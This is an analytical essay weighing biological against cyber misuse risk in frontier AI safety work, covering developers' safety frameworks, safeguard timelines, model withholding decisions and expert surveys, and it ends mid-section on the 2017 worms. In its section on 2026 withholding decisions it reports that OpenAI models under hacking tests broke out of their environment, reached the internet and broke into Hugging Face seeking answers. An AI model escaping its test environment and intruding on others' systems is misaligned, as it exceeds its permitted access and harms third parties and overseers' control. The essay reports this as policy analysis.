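# Does the severity of engineered pandemics justify putting biological risk first in frontier AI safety?

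## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, including whether it can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose one of these companies has money for one more evaluation team, a handful of people who design such tests and run them on each new model. The team can work on biology or cyber, but not both. A director who picks biology will probably argue that an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people and that no cyberattack could kill nearly as many.

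That reason may be a good one, but it leaves out several things the choice depends on, including how likely each disaster is and how much the new team could do about it. Most people in this dispute think both dangers deserve attention, but they disagree about which should get the next team.

### Terms

A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes what its member companies' frameworks have in common. The developer names the key risks, sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards once a model crosses one. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets one at a model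 that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. *Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse, such as a filter that blocks answers about bioweapons, or a rule that only vetted users may reach certain functions. Most safeguards fail on an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the example of a trial in which an AI system enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise an influenza virus. A model that only repeats what any search engine would find provides no uplift, even if the information is alarming.

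*Severity* is how much harm an event does if it happens. A pandemic that kills a million people is more severe than a ransomware attack that closes a hospital for a week, however likely each is. *Likelihood* is the probability that the event happens in a stated period, such as 1% per year. *Expected harm* is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance per year of 10,000 deaths comes to 100 expected deaths a year.

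For misuse of AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm of an attack pathway $j$ as

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_{\text{success},j} \times h_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_{\text{success},j}$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ the expected harm of a success. What AI adds is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, summed over pathways:

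$$\Delta E[H_{\text{AI}}] = \sum_j \left( E[H_{j,\text{AI}}] - E[H_{j,\text{baseline}}] \right)$$

AI can raise any of the three factors. A chatbot that coaches a novice through laboratory work mostly raises the chance of success, and a tool that helps design a worse virus raises the harm per success. Software that runs thousands of break-ins at once raises the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues multiply the result by a figure that depends on how the developer releases the model. They set it at 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights.

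*Tail harm* is the harm from a risk's rarest and most extreme outcomes, such as the rare computer worm that shuts down a country's banks. An expected-harm figure includes tail harm but doesn't show how much of the total it accounts for. A thousand expected deaths a year could mean a thousand deaths every year or a million deaths once every thousand years.

*Tractability* is how much an additional unit of effort reduces a risk. For example, a risk is tractable when testers find a gap in a filter and engineers close it within a week, but not when adding ten more testers would leave the odds of an attack unchanged.

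### What "biological" and "cyber" cover

Both words cover dangers that have little in common. Righetti's list of biological agents includes epidemic pathogens such as smallpox or the 1918 influenza, bacteria such as anthrax that an attacker might spray from a plane, toxins such as ricin, and blights that destroy crops. It also includes "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which existing creatures might be unable to break down.

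The severity argument rests on agents that spread from person to person, especially engineered viruses. Anthrax does not spread this way, so its toll depends on how much the attacker makes and how well he disperses it. A transmissible virus multiplies in its victims, so even a small release can become a large outbreak. Righetti puts epidemic agents first because they are more capable than most other threats of causing catastrophic numbers of deaths. He defines an epidemic as any transmissible outbreak with more than 10,000 excess deaths in three years, which includes the 2009 swine flu but excludes the 2001 anthrax letters.

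Most of the familiar precedents fall on the other side of that line. *Artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that people who work on biological risk often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground. The cult used sarin, a chemical agent, in that attack, so it is a precedent for the motive but not for the use of a biological weapon.

Cyber risk is at least as varied. It includes fraud and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) also lists industrial and state espionage, and attacks that do physical damage, such as the Stuxnet worm's attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges and Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The paper focuses on worms that wipe or encrypt data on every machine they enter, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in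 2017. A worm copies itself from computer to computer without further work by the attacker, so it is the closest cyber equivalent of a contagious virus.

Halstead and Righetti think one skill, writing what they call elite exploits, holds such worms back. An elite exploit is code that breaks into software on more than ten million systems, gives the intruder a high degree of control, and needs no click from the victim. Under their proposed test, AI provides uplift if it enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write one in three months of full-time work.

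People can easily compare the wrong parts of these two ranges. Comparing an engineered pandemic with everyday card fraud sets an extreme biological event against routine cyber harm. Comparing the world's yearly cybercrime losses with the death toll of past bioterrorism makes the opposite mistake.

### The case for biological priority

The director's one sentence expands into four premises.

1. Biology's worst case is far worse than cyber's.
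2. AI materially raises the chance of that worst case.
3. Effort should follow the worst case, or an expected harm that the worst case drives.
4. Developers' effort reduces the biological risk at least as well as it would reduce the cyber risk.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to holding all of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" and adds that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and certainly would not do so on the same scale. He argues that the people who could build a contagious weapon today have long training and a lot to lose, and rarely want to kill at random. Those who do want to kill at random rarely have the skill or patience to build one, but he argues that a sufficiently capable model would give them the skill.

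Others also think AI raises the chance of an attack. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that barriers to bioterrorism are already falling and that AI will lower them faster. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he expects biology to have its "Mythos moment", a reference to the Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm in 2026. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that how much the chance rises depends on whom the tools help most. They might help an untrained loner, or only people who already have a doctorate and a laboratory, who are far fewer.

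*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest statement of the view that effort should go first to the worst possible outcomes. It recommends that evaluators look first for abilities that could cause pandemics in people, animals or plants, whether through malice or by accident, because there may be little chance to stop such an event once it has begun. However, the paper only sets priorities within biology, so using its principle to rank biological risk above cyber risk extends it to a comparison the paper does not make. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents similar reasoning for a general audience. It describes AI leaders' worst private fear, a pathogen made with AI, as unlikely but still grave.

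The premise about developers' effort has the thinnest support, and Amodei's essay can be used to argue for or against it. He thinks society will defend itself badly against a released pathogen, because the agent spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment need huge numbers of people to cooperate quickly. Protection therefore has to come mostly from prevention, which includes a developer's filters, and that favours the biology team. But he also says he dwells less on cyber partly because defence there may be more tractable and could keep pace with attackers if people invest in it. A director with one team to place could take that as a reason to invest in cyber. The two points are compatible if one distinguishes what society can do after an attack from what a developer can do before it, and the premise concerns only the developer.

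### The cyber critique

The opposing position, as given here, is a reconstruction from the work of authors who mostly write about cyber or about biology, without ranking the two.

1. Cyber's worst case is catastrophic too, so severity alone does not settle the order.
2. AI-enabled cyber harm is likelier and nearer than an AI-enabled pandemic, and the usual figures undercount it.
3. Effort should follow expected harm over the whole range of outcomes, including frequent and moderate ones.
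4. A further unit of developers' effort prevents more harm in cyber than in biology.

To support the claim about cyber's worst case, the critic can cite Dubber and Lazar (2025), who argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous cyber-weapons open a credible path to catastrophe. The critic does not strictly need their argument, because if cyber harm is common enough, its expected harm can exceed that of biological risk even with a much milder worst case.

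The claim that cyber harm is nearer has the widest backing. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Juraj Jánošík of the security firm ESET says of AI-enabled cybercrime, "We've seen it's already happening." *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, adds that AI makes attacks faster, larger and more complex, and that the costs may favour the attacker. Even Amodei acknowledges that AI-led cyberattacks have happened and biological ones have not. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was asking for mandatory outside tests for cyber, biological and two other dangers, and he put neither biology nor cyber first.

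Even John Halstead, who co-wrote the report on worms, told Transformer that his team leaned towards the "more cyber-chill takes" on catastrophic attacks with the models of the time. The report, which came out later, says that models' ability to write exploits has improved dramatically since its survey.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that nobody can say whether a 10% rise in cybercrime should trigger safeguards, or only a doubling, without knowing how much cybercrime there is now. The critic can build on this modest point about undercounting.

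In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI questions reasoning from the worst case. She argues that attackers choose weapons that serve a purpose, and that a virus is a poor choice because nobody can time or aim it. The planning help that AI gives a would-be bioterrorist also helps someone with a bomb or a hacking tool, so AI has not yet done much to make the virus the better choice. She thinks advocacy groups have incentives to dwell on worst cases. If she is right, the case for biological priority is weak in its claim about likelihood as well as its rule for allocating effort. Anterola and colleagues, who are not critics of biological priority, provide the alternative rule by taking expected harm as the basic quantity for both fields.

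On where effort would achieve more, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that the world is badly prepared for pandemics and worse prepared for cyber catastrophe, because security specialists do not usually model it. That claim is about society as a whole, and a developer's testers cannot always help in a neglected field. Halstead and Righetti, who come closer to the director's problem, see a prima facie case that developers should test whether models can write elite exploits, though the experts they surveyed disagreed about which safeguards would then reduce the risk most.

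Some criticism of the present focus on pandemics does not favour cyber. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary that TIME published in full, calls the field "overly focused" on the lone attacker with a virus. It recommends more work on chemical weapons, explosives and agents that do not spread, and on attacks by states and terrorist groups. A director who agreed might move the new team off pandemics without assigning it to cyber.

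### Three readings of "justified by severity"

The director's claim that severity justifies the choice can mean that the team should work on the worst imaginable event, whatever its probability. It can also mean that severity makes biology's expected harm larger than cyber's. Or it can mean that, because so much is at stake, a team will prevent more harm in biology than in cyber. An example with invented figures shows that these are different claims.

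| | Engineered epidemic | Attacks on hospital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 200 |
| Share of the risk that one more team removes | one half | one tenth |
| Deaths the team prevents per year | 50 | 20 |

The team would work on the epidemic if we ranked the two risks by severity alone, since the epidemic is a thousand times as severe, and on the hospitals if we ranked them by expected harm. Ranking by benefit per unit of effort would favor the epidemic again, but only because of the generous guess that one team could halve the risk. If the team could remove only a twentieth of it, it would prevent five deaths a year by working on biology and twenty by working on cyber.

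The readings also need different premises. Ranking by severity alone needs only the gap between the fields' worst cases and a rule that nothing else counts. That rule is hard to accept, since the team would have to prioritize mirror life over influenza, and then any hazard that someone could describe as worse over mirror life. Amodei asks only that obscure but enormous dangers count among the first-class risks, not that they always come first. Ranking by expected harm needs a probability for each field and a way to compare deaths with financial losses. Ranking by benefit per unit of effort needs all of that and an estimate of what the team would achieve, and it is the only one of the three that answers the director's question.

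## Whether biology does dominate developers' safety work

Before weighing the two risks, the director should find out where existing teams work, because an extra team usually adds less where there are already ten than where there are none. The cyber critique also assumes that developers put biology first. If they stopped doing so in 2026, part of the critique is out of date.

Whether biology dominates a developer's safety work depends on whether we look at the thresholds it writes down, the safeguards it switches on, the models it holds back, the money and staff it assigns, or what its leaders say they fear. There are almost no public figures for money and staff.

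### Written thresholds

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer whose written policy puts biology first. The current version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets four thresholds, none of which concerns cyber risk. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The others concern AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research.

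The first weapons threshold covers known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The second covers new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can stand in for a very rare kind of expert. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes. Without AI, that team could design and deploy a new agent only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. In a footnote, Anthropic limits this second threshold to weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, so severity is part of the definition.

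Both thresholds also cover chemical weapons, so even at Anthropic some of the effort counted as "biological" goes to weapons that the argument for putting biological risk first doesn't address.

Anthropic's earlier policies did mention cyber. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, points out that Anthropic said only that cyber operations "require significant investigation". Version 2.2, from May 2025, described the worrying abilities in more detail, including finding chains of previously unknown software flaws, writing complex malware and running large intrusions that defenders struggle to detect. But Anthropic added that the exact threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues observe that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without settling either, although Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability.

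Bad timing does not seem to explain this. Two months later, Anthropic decided that a new model was too good at hacking for general release, and it has since revised the policy three times, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, without adding a threshold for cyber. The May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the July revision changed the one for automated research. Anthropic had not issued a newer version by mid-November, even though its own models and OpenAI's had broken into real organisations' computers during tests that summer.

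The missing threshold matters less than it would have in 2025, when crossing a threshold required Anthropic to upgrade its safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

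OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, and it sets the same two levels for each. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

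Google DeepMind also tracks both fields. Its September 2025 framework has a single cyber level, which a model reaches when its help with high-impact attacks would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues think this describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High level. A model could still reach High but not DeepMind's level, because High depends on what the model can do, while DeepMind's level depends on how much damage would follow compared with a world without generative AI. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic has a cyber level equivalent to OpenAI's Critical.

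So one of the three developers ranks biology above cyber in its written policy. OpenAI's text may change soon. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first set out there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version does not appear to be public yet.

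### Safeguards and their dates

A written threshold requires very little of a developer until a model comes near it. The dates when developers switched on safeguards are better evidence of effort, and safeguards for biology clearly came first.

| Date | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections | |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time | |
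| February 2026 | | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| August 2026 | Anthropic makes its biology filters block fewer harmless questions | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that falls short of new security rules |
| September 2026 | Anthropic widens access for vetted life scientists | OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model |
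| October 2026 | Anthropic finishes an automated system for attacking its own weapons filters | Anthropic offers vetted security staff three levels of access |

Both steps in 2025 were precautions. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for known weapons, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. OpenAI reasoned the same way about biological risk from ChatGPT agent in July, about seven months before it did so about hacking, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

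Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists the stricter protections. Filters check conversations as they happen, and Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways around them. It also searches for tricks that defeat the filters on almost any question, manually vets the users it exempts, and guards the model's weights against theft. Its less capable models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, had only training to refuse harmful requests and a channel for reporting flaws.

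The same priority guided Anthropic's research on the filters. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding more holes in its filters than all outside participants in its reward scheme combined, and it focused this work on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated attacks with what outsiders had found between April and September.

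On the same day, Anthropic announced a larger programme for cyber. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and that security professionals who pass its vetting can get models with fewer blocks. Anthropic had been running two such access programmes for six months. No threshold in its written policy required any of this, so anyone who judged its cyber effort by those thresholds would have missed most of it.

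By then the biology filters were getting looser. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the filters blocked many ordinary biology questions, Hindustan Times reports, and an update in August cut these mistaken blocks by about 85%. Anthropic still warned in the same disclosure that a malicious user could use the model's skill at biology to develop weapons, and The Irish Times reported in September that Fable still handed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. But a customer with an ordinary technical question could now expect restrictions in either field.

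### What developers held back in 2026

The most drastic thing a developer can do with a finished model is to withhold it from release. In 2026, the best-known decisions to withhold a model concerned hacking.

The first concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find severe software flaws automatically. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April and offered it through Project Glasswing to organisations that secure the most critical software, so they could repair their systems first.

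OpenAI reached a similar point with Astra in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's preliminary finding that it could not rule out the Critical level in cyber. OpenAI paused any activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encrypted weights, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and later that month began to release GPT-6 Astra with limits on who could use its full hacking ability.

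Between these two decisions, OpenAI had a safety incident that involved hacking rather than biology. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, reports that in July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models on tasks that included some without a solution. The models found flaws in OpenAI's own systems, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently in search of answers. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model could meet its safety standards.

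The models did the hacking at Hugging Face themselves, without any misuse by a customer, and much of what OpenAI changed afterwards concerns whether its models behave as intended and stay inside their test environments. The director's new team would work on misuse, so only some of the summer's pauses are evidence about its field. The same complication applies to Anthropic's risk estimates. In August Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents with its own models. Anthropic therefore counted those incidents towards the risk of sabotage by AI, and its framework has no cyber category.

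The release decisions also don't show that developers came to see cyber as the more serious danger. Even a company with the strictest biological threshold would hold back a model that became good at hacking first. Mythos and Astra show that developers will sacrifice a lot over cyber risk. The closest equivalent in biology is Fable, which Anthropic released with an older model answering most of the biology questions.

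### Money and staff

Staffing and spending matter most to the director, and the public knows least about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish how many people or how much money they assign to biological and to cyber misuse. The available figures do not show this split. According to Profile.ru, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power those models use. That is a large expense, but the monitoring looks for break-ins, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to get round safeguards, so it cannot be counted as spending on either field of misuse. OpenAI also runs a $50,000 reward scheme for vetted outsiders who can break its biological safeguards, a trivial sum for a company of its size.

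Page counts in Anthropic's risk reports are a crude measure of its priorities. In the February report, the two chapters on chemical and biological weapons took up 24 pages, the chapter on sabotage by AI systems took up 45, and cyber misuse had no chapter. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the sabotage chapter fills at least 67 of 186 pages. Page counts are weak evidence about budgets, since a chapter may be long because its argument is difficult. But they do suggest that biology dominates only in comparison with cyber. Among all the risks Anthropic worries about, misaligned AI would probably rank ahead of both.

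The largest public sum goes to biology, though most of the safety work it pays for will happen outside the developers. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab as part of a £165 million national initiative. Hindustan Times reports that the lab has £100 million in government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company commitments are presumably additional to the £165 million, since they could exceed it. The lab is meant both to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, so an unknown share of the companies' money will go to drug discovery.

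### What people in the field say they fear

The most ambitious attempt to rank AI's dangers is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. It is a Delphi study, which means the panel answered the same questions in several rounds, here three in late 2025. Between rounds, members saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

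The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to late 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective steps against the risk. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage, or caused intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

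"Weapons and cyberattacks" ranked near the top. The experts gave it a 21.0% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing more is done (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and a 12% chance if practical steps are taken. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose it, more than any other risk.

However, the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, groups cyber weapons in this category with autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 19% chance of a $100 billion cyberattack and a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic, and another thinks the reverse. If we ignore the small chance of both happening, each would answer 21%. The study's figure does not separate the two risks, so neither side of this dispute can use it to rank biology and cyber.

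The panel's total for cyber harm is split across at least three categories. "Dangerous capabilities", which scored 21.5%, also covers both weapons development and hacking, and AI-enabled fraud has its own category.

I would not rely heavily on the numbers, because the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with practical steps against it.

Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same period, though for a much more extreme catastrophe (800 million deaths in one case). Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies. The panel finished before Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, and its members might answer differently now.

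Axios cited the study in its article on AI leaders' private fears but left out the cyber half of the category. The article, which is about pathogens, gives a 12% chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. A reader could easily conclude that the experts had put the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 12%, or even 24%. The experts gave no figure for that, and the two percentages should not be added together because the categories overlap.

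The journalists' own reporting is the best evidence that biology still dominates what developers' leaders fear. They say that they ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and that nearly all of them name a killer pathogen. But Axios gives neither names nor a count. The question also prompts people to name the worst thing they can imagine, and a leader who answers "a pathogen" could still assign the next team to cyber risks.

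In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta signed an open letter on synthetic DNA. It asks the US government to require all companies that make DNA to order, and all makers of DNA synthesis machines, to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify customers' identities. Congress has not yet passed such a law. Rival companies rarely agree on a request for regulation, so the letter is good evidence that their leaders are concerned about biological risk, but it is weak evidence of how much work the companies put into reducing it, because the proposed duties would fall mainly on DNA suppliers.

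Some executives also talk as if cyber had come first. The Irish Times describes a growing belief in the industry that biology may be the next field to need securing, after cybersecurity. At an event in June, Amodei said that AI companies had had "the benefit of seeing the window turn on for cyber", and that the sciences would need similar programmes of vetted access. Yet his company had been filtering biology questions since May 2025. He probably meant that the danger became obvious to everyone in cyber first, although the precautions against biological misuse are older.

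### Why biology came first

Severity is part of the explanation, as the comparison with COVID-19 in Anthropic's threshold shows, but it cannot be all of it. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Nuclear and radiological weapons are surely severe, but they did not meet all five conditions in 2025, and OpenAI left them in a category for further research. Biology and cyber both met the conditions, which explains why OpenAI tracks them but gives no reason to put one above the other.

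If anything, cyber meets the condition about measurement better than biology does. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, told The Irish Times that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology usually takes slow, expensive laboratory work. Steph Guerra of RAND added that nobody can test the whole path to a biological weapon, because that would mean having someone build one.

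Anthropic's history suggests a more mundane reason for the gap in its own policy, the difficulty of setting a threshold for hacking. In May 2025 the company wrote that hacking could pose serious risks but that it did not yet know where that threshold should be. It had set one for weapons by asking whether a model helps someone with an undergraduate degree make them. Hacking is harder to divide this way because, as Anthropic says of cybersecurity, defenders and attackers use the same skills to find flaws. Much of biology has the same problem, as the mistaken blocks on Fable 5 showed, so the difference is one of degree.

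Biology also offers a control that is unusually easy to ask for. The signatories of the DNA letter call screening "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available". Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most people would have to order it or buy a machine that makes it. Hacking doesn't depend on a comparable supplier. This difference helps explain why executives can agree on a public request about biology, but it explains less well why they put filters in their own products.

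### For which years the claim holds

The claim that biology dominates fits 2025 best. From May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had their strictest misuse safeguards switched on for biology but had taken no equivalent step for cyber. Even then, OpenAI's written thresholds treated the two fields alike.

In 2026, biology dominates Anthropic's written policy and, if Axios is right, most AI leaders' private fears. However, cyber was the main concern in decisions to withhold models from April onwards. Product safeguards largely neglected cyber in the summer of 2025 but now restrict both fields heavily. Critics can still fairly object that Anthropic has not committed in writing to restricting hacking, because the company could relax its current restrictions without breaking its own policy.

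None of this shows how many people work on each problem. Outsiders cannot currently find that out, but a director can count the people on the company's own teams, and that count should carry more weight than anything the company has published.

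## How bad the worst case could be in each domain

The case for putting biological risk first starts from the claim that the worst case in biology is far worse than the worst case in cyber. The size of that gap depends heavily on whether "worst case" means the worst event on record, the worst that the evidence makes plausible, or the worst that anyone has imagined.

### Why a contagious agent has no fixed ceiling

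The harm from most weapons, including anthrax, depends on how much the attacker makes. A contagious agent isn't limited in this way because the people it infects spread it further. Suppose each infected person infects two others. Ten cases lead to twenty new ones, then forty, and the twentieth round of infection adds about ten million. Starting from one case instead of ten would delay this by three or four rounds, if the outbreak did not die out by chance first. So the size of the release mostly affects the timing. Growth slows when enough people are immune or have stopped meeting one another, which does not depend on the attacker's budget.

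The death toll is the number of people infected multiplied by the share of them who die. A disease that infected 30% of the world's 8 billion people and killed 2% of those infected would kill 48 million.

Natural pandemics have reached that scale. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 is usually estimated to have killed about 50 million people, though published figures run from about 17 million to 100 million. The world then had about 1.8 billion people, so the same share of today's population would be roughly 230 million. The World Health Organization estimates that there were about 15 million excess deaths during the first two years of COVID-19. Some pandemics are much milder. The 2009 swine flu probably killed a few hundred thousand people.

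These figures show that a pathogen can kill tens of millions of people, but not that an attacker could obtain or build one that deadly. Known deliberate attacks have killed far fewer. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Japan's army killed many more when it spread disease in China during the Second World War, although historians disagree widely about the toll. No known attack has started a pandemic. The natural record is enough to support a claim about severity, but the 1918 pandemic is not a precedent for bioterrorism.

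### Engineered agents and mirror life

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biological risk, thinks an engineered agent could be worse than anything in nature. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he objects to the saying that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist. He argues that engineers already make materials much stronger than natural ones, so nature's worst pathogens are not the worst possible either.

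The best evidence that AI could help create an engineered pandemic is an experiment from September 2025, in which scientists used an AI model to design genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria, then built working viruses from them in a laboratory. This shows that AI can help design a functioning virus, but infecting bacteria in a laboratory is a long way from spreading through a human population. A pandemic virus would also be harder to test than a new material. An engineer can measure the strength of an alloy on a bench and try again, but nobody can measure how a disease would spread around the world without causing a pandemic.

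The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* makes a more cautious claim. It warns that AI tools for engineering living systems increase the risk of an accidental or deliberate release that could cause a global catastrophe. That could be true even if no engineered agent were ever worse than the worst natural ones, because making a natural catastrophe easier to reproduce would be enough to increase the risk.

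The forum post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* goes much further. It describes a hypothetical laboratory that develops a highly transmissible plague that kills everyone it infects. No known human disease has both properties. The post is useful as a statement of what people fear, but it gives no reason to think such a plague is biologically possible.

Scientists have warned about mirror life. Amodei writes that if no existing creature could break down a mirror organism, it might spread uncontrollably, crowd out other life and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. He also says that complete mirror organisms would be very difficult to make and that scientists are substantially uncertain about both their creation and their effects. According to a 2024 scientific report, someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within "one to few decades".

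The extreme outcome is uncertain because nobody has made a mirror organism or knows how one would fare outdoors. The molecular mismatch with ordinary life that protected it might also make ordinary food harder for it to use. Mirror life belongs on a list of things to prevent, but treating it as biology's worst case relies on conjecture.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranks biological risk above cyber risk and describes a major biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", a scale that the pandemic record suggests is possible. He gives two reasons for the ranking, and only one, the lower death toll of cyberattacks, concerns severity. He states it in half a sentence and does not estimate what the worst cyberattack would do. Estimating that requires the record of past cyberattacks and the few attempts to extrapolate from it.

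### The worst cyberattacks so far

The two most destructive worms of recent years appeared within weeks of each other in 2017. WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began to spread on 12 May. It reached 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to Johnson (2017). It would probably have spread much further, but its code was written to stop encrypting files if a gibberish web address led to a live page. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, and the damage slowed sharply.

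NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, followed in June and spread to large companies around the world. It wiped whole disks, so victims could not get their files back even if they paid. The White House attributed it to Russia's military in 2018 (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018), having already attributed WannaCry to North Korea.

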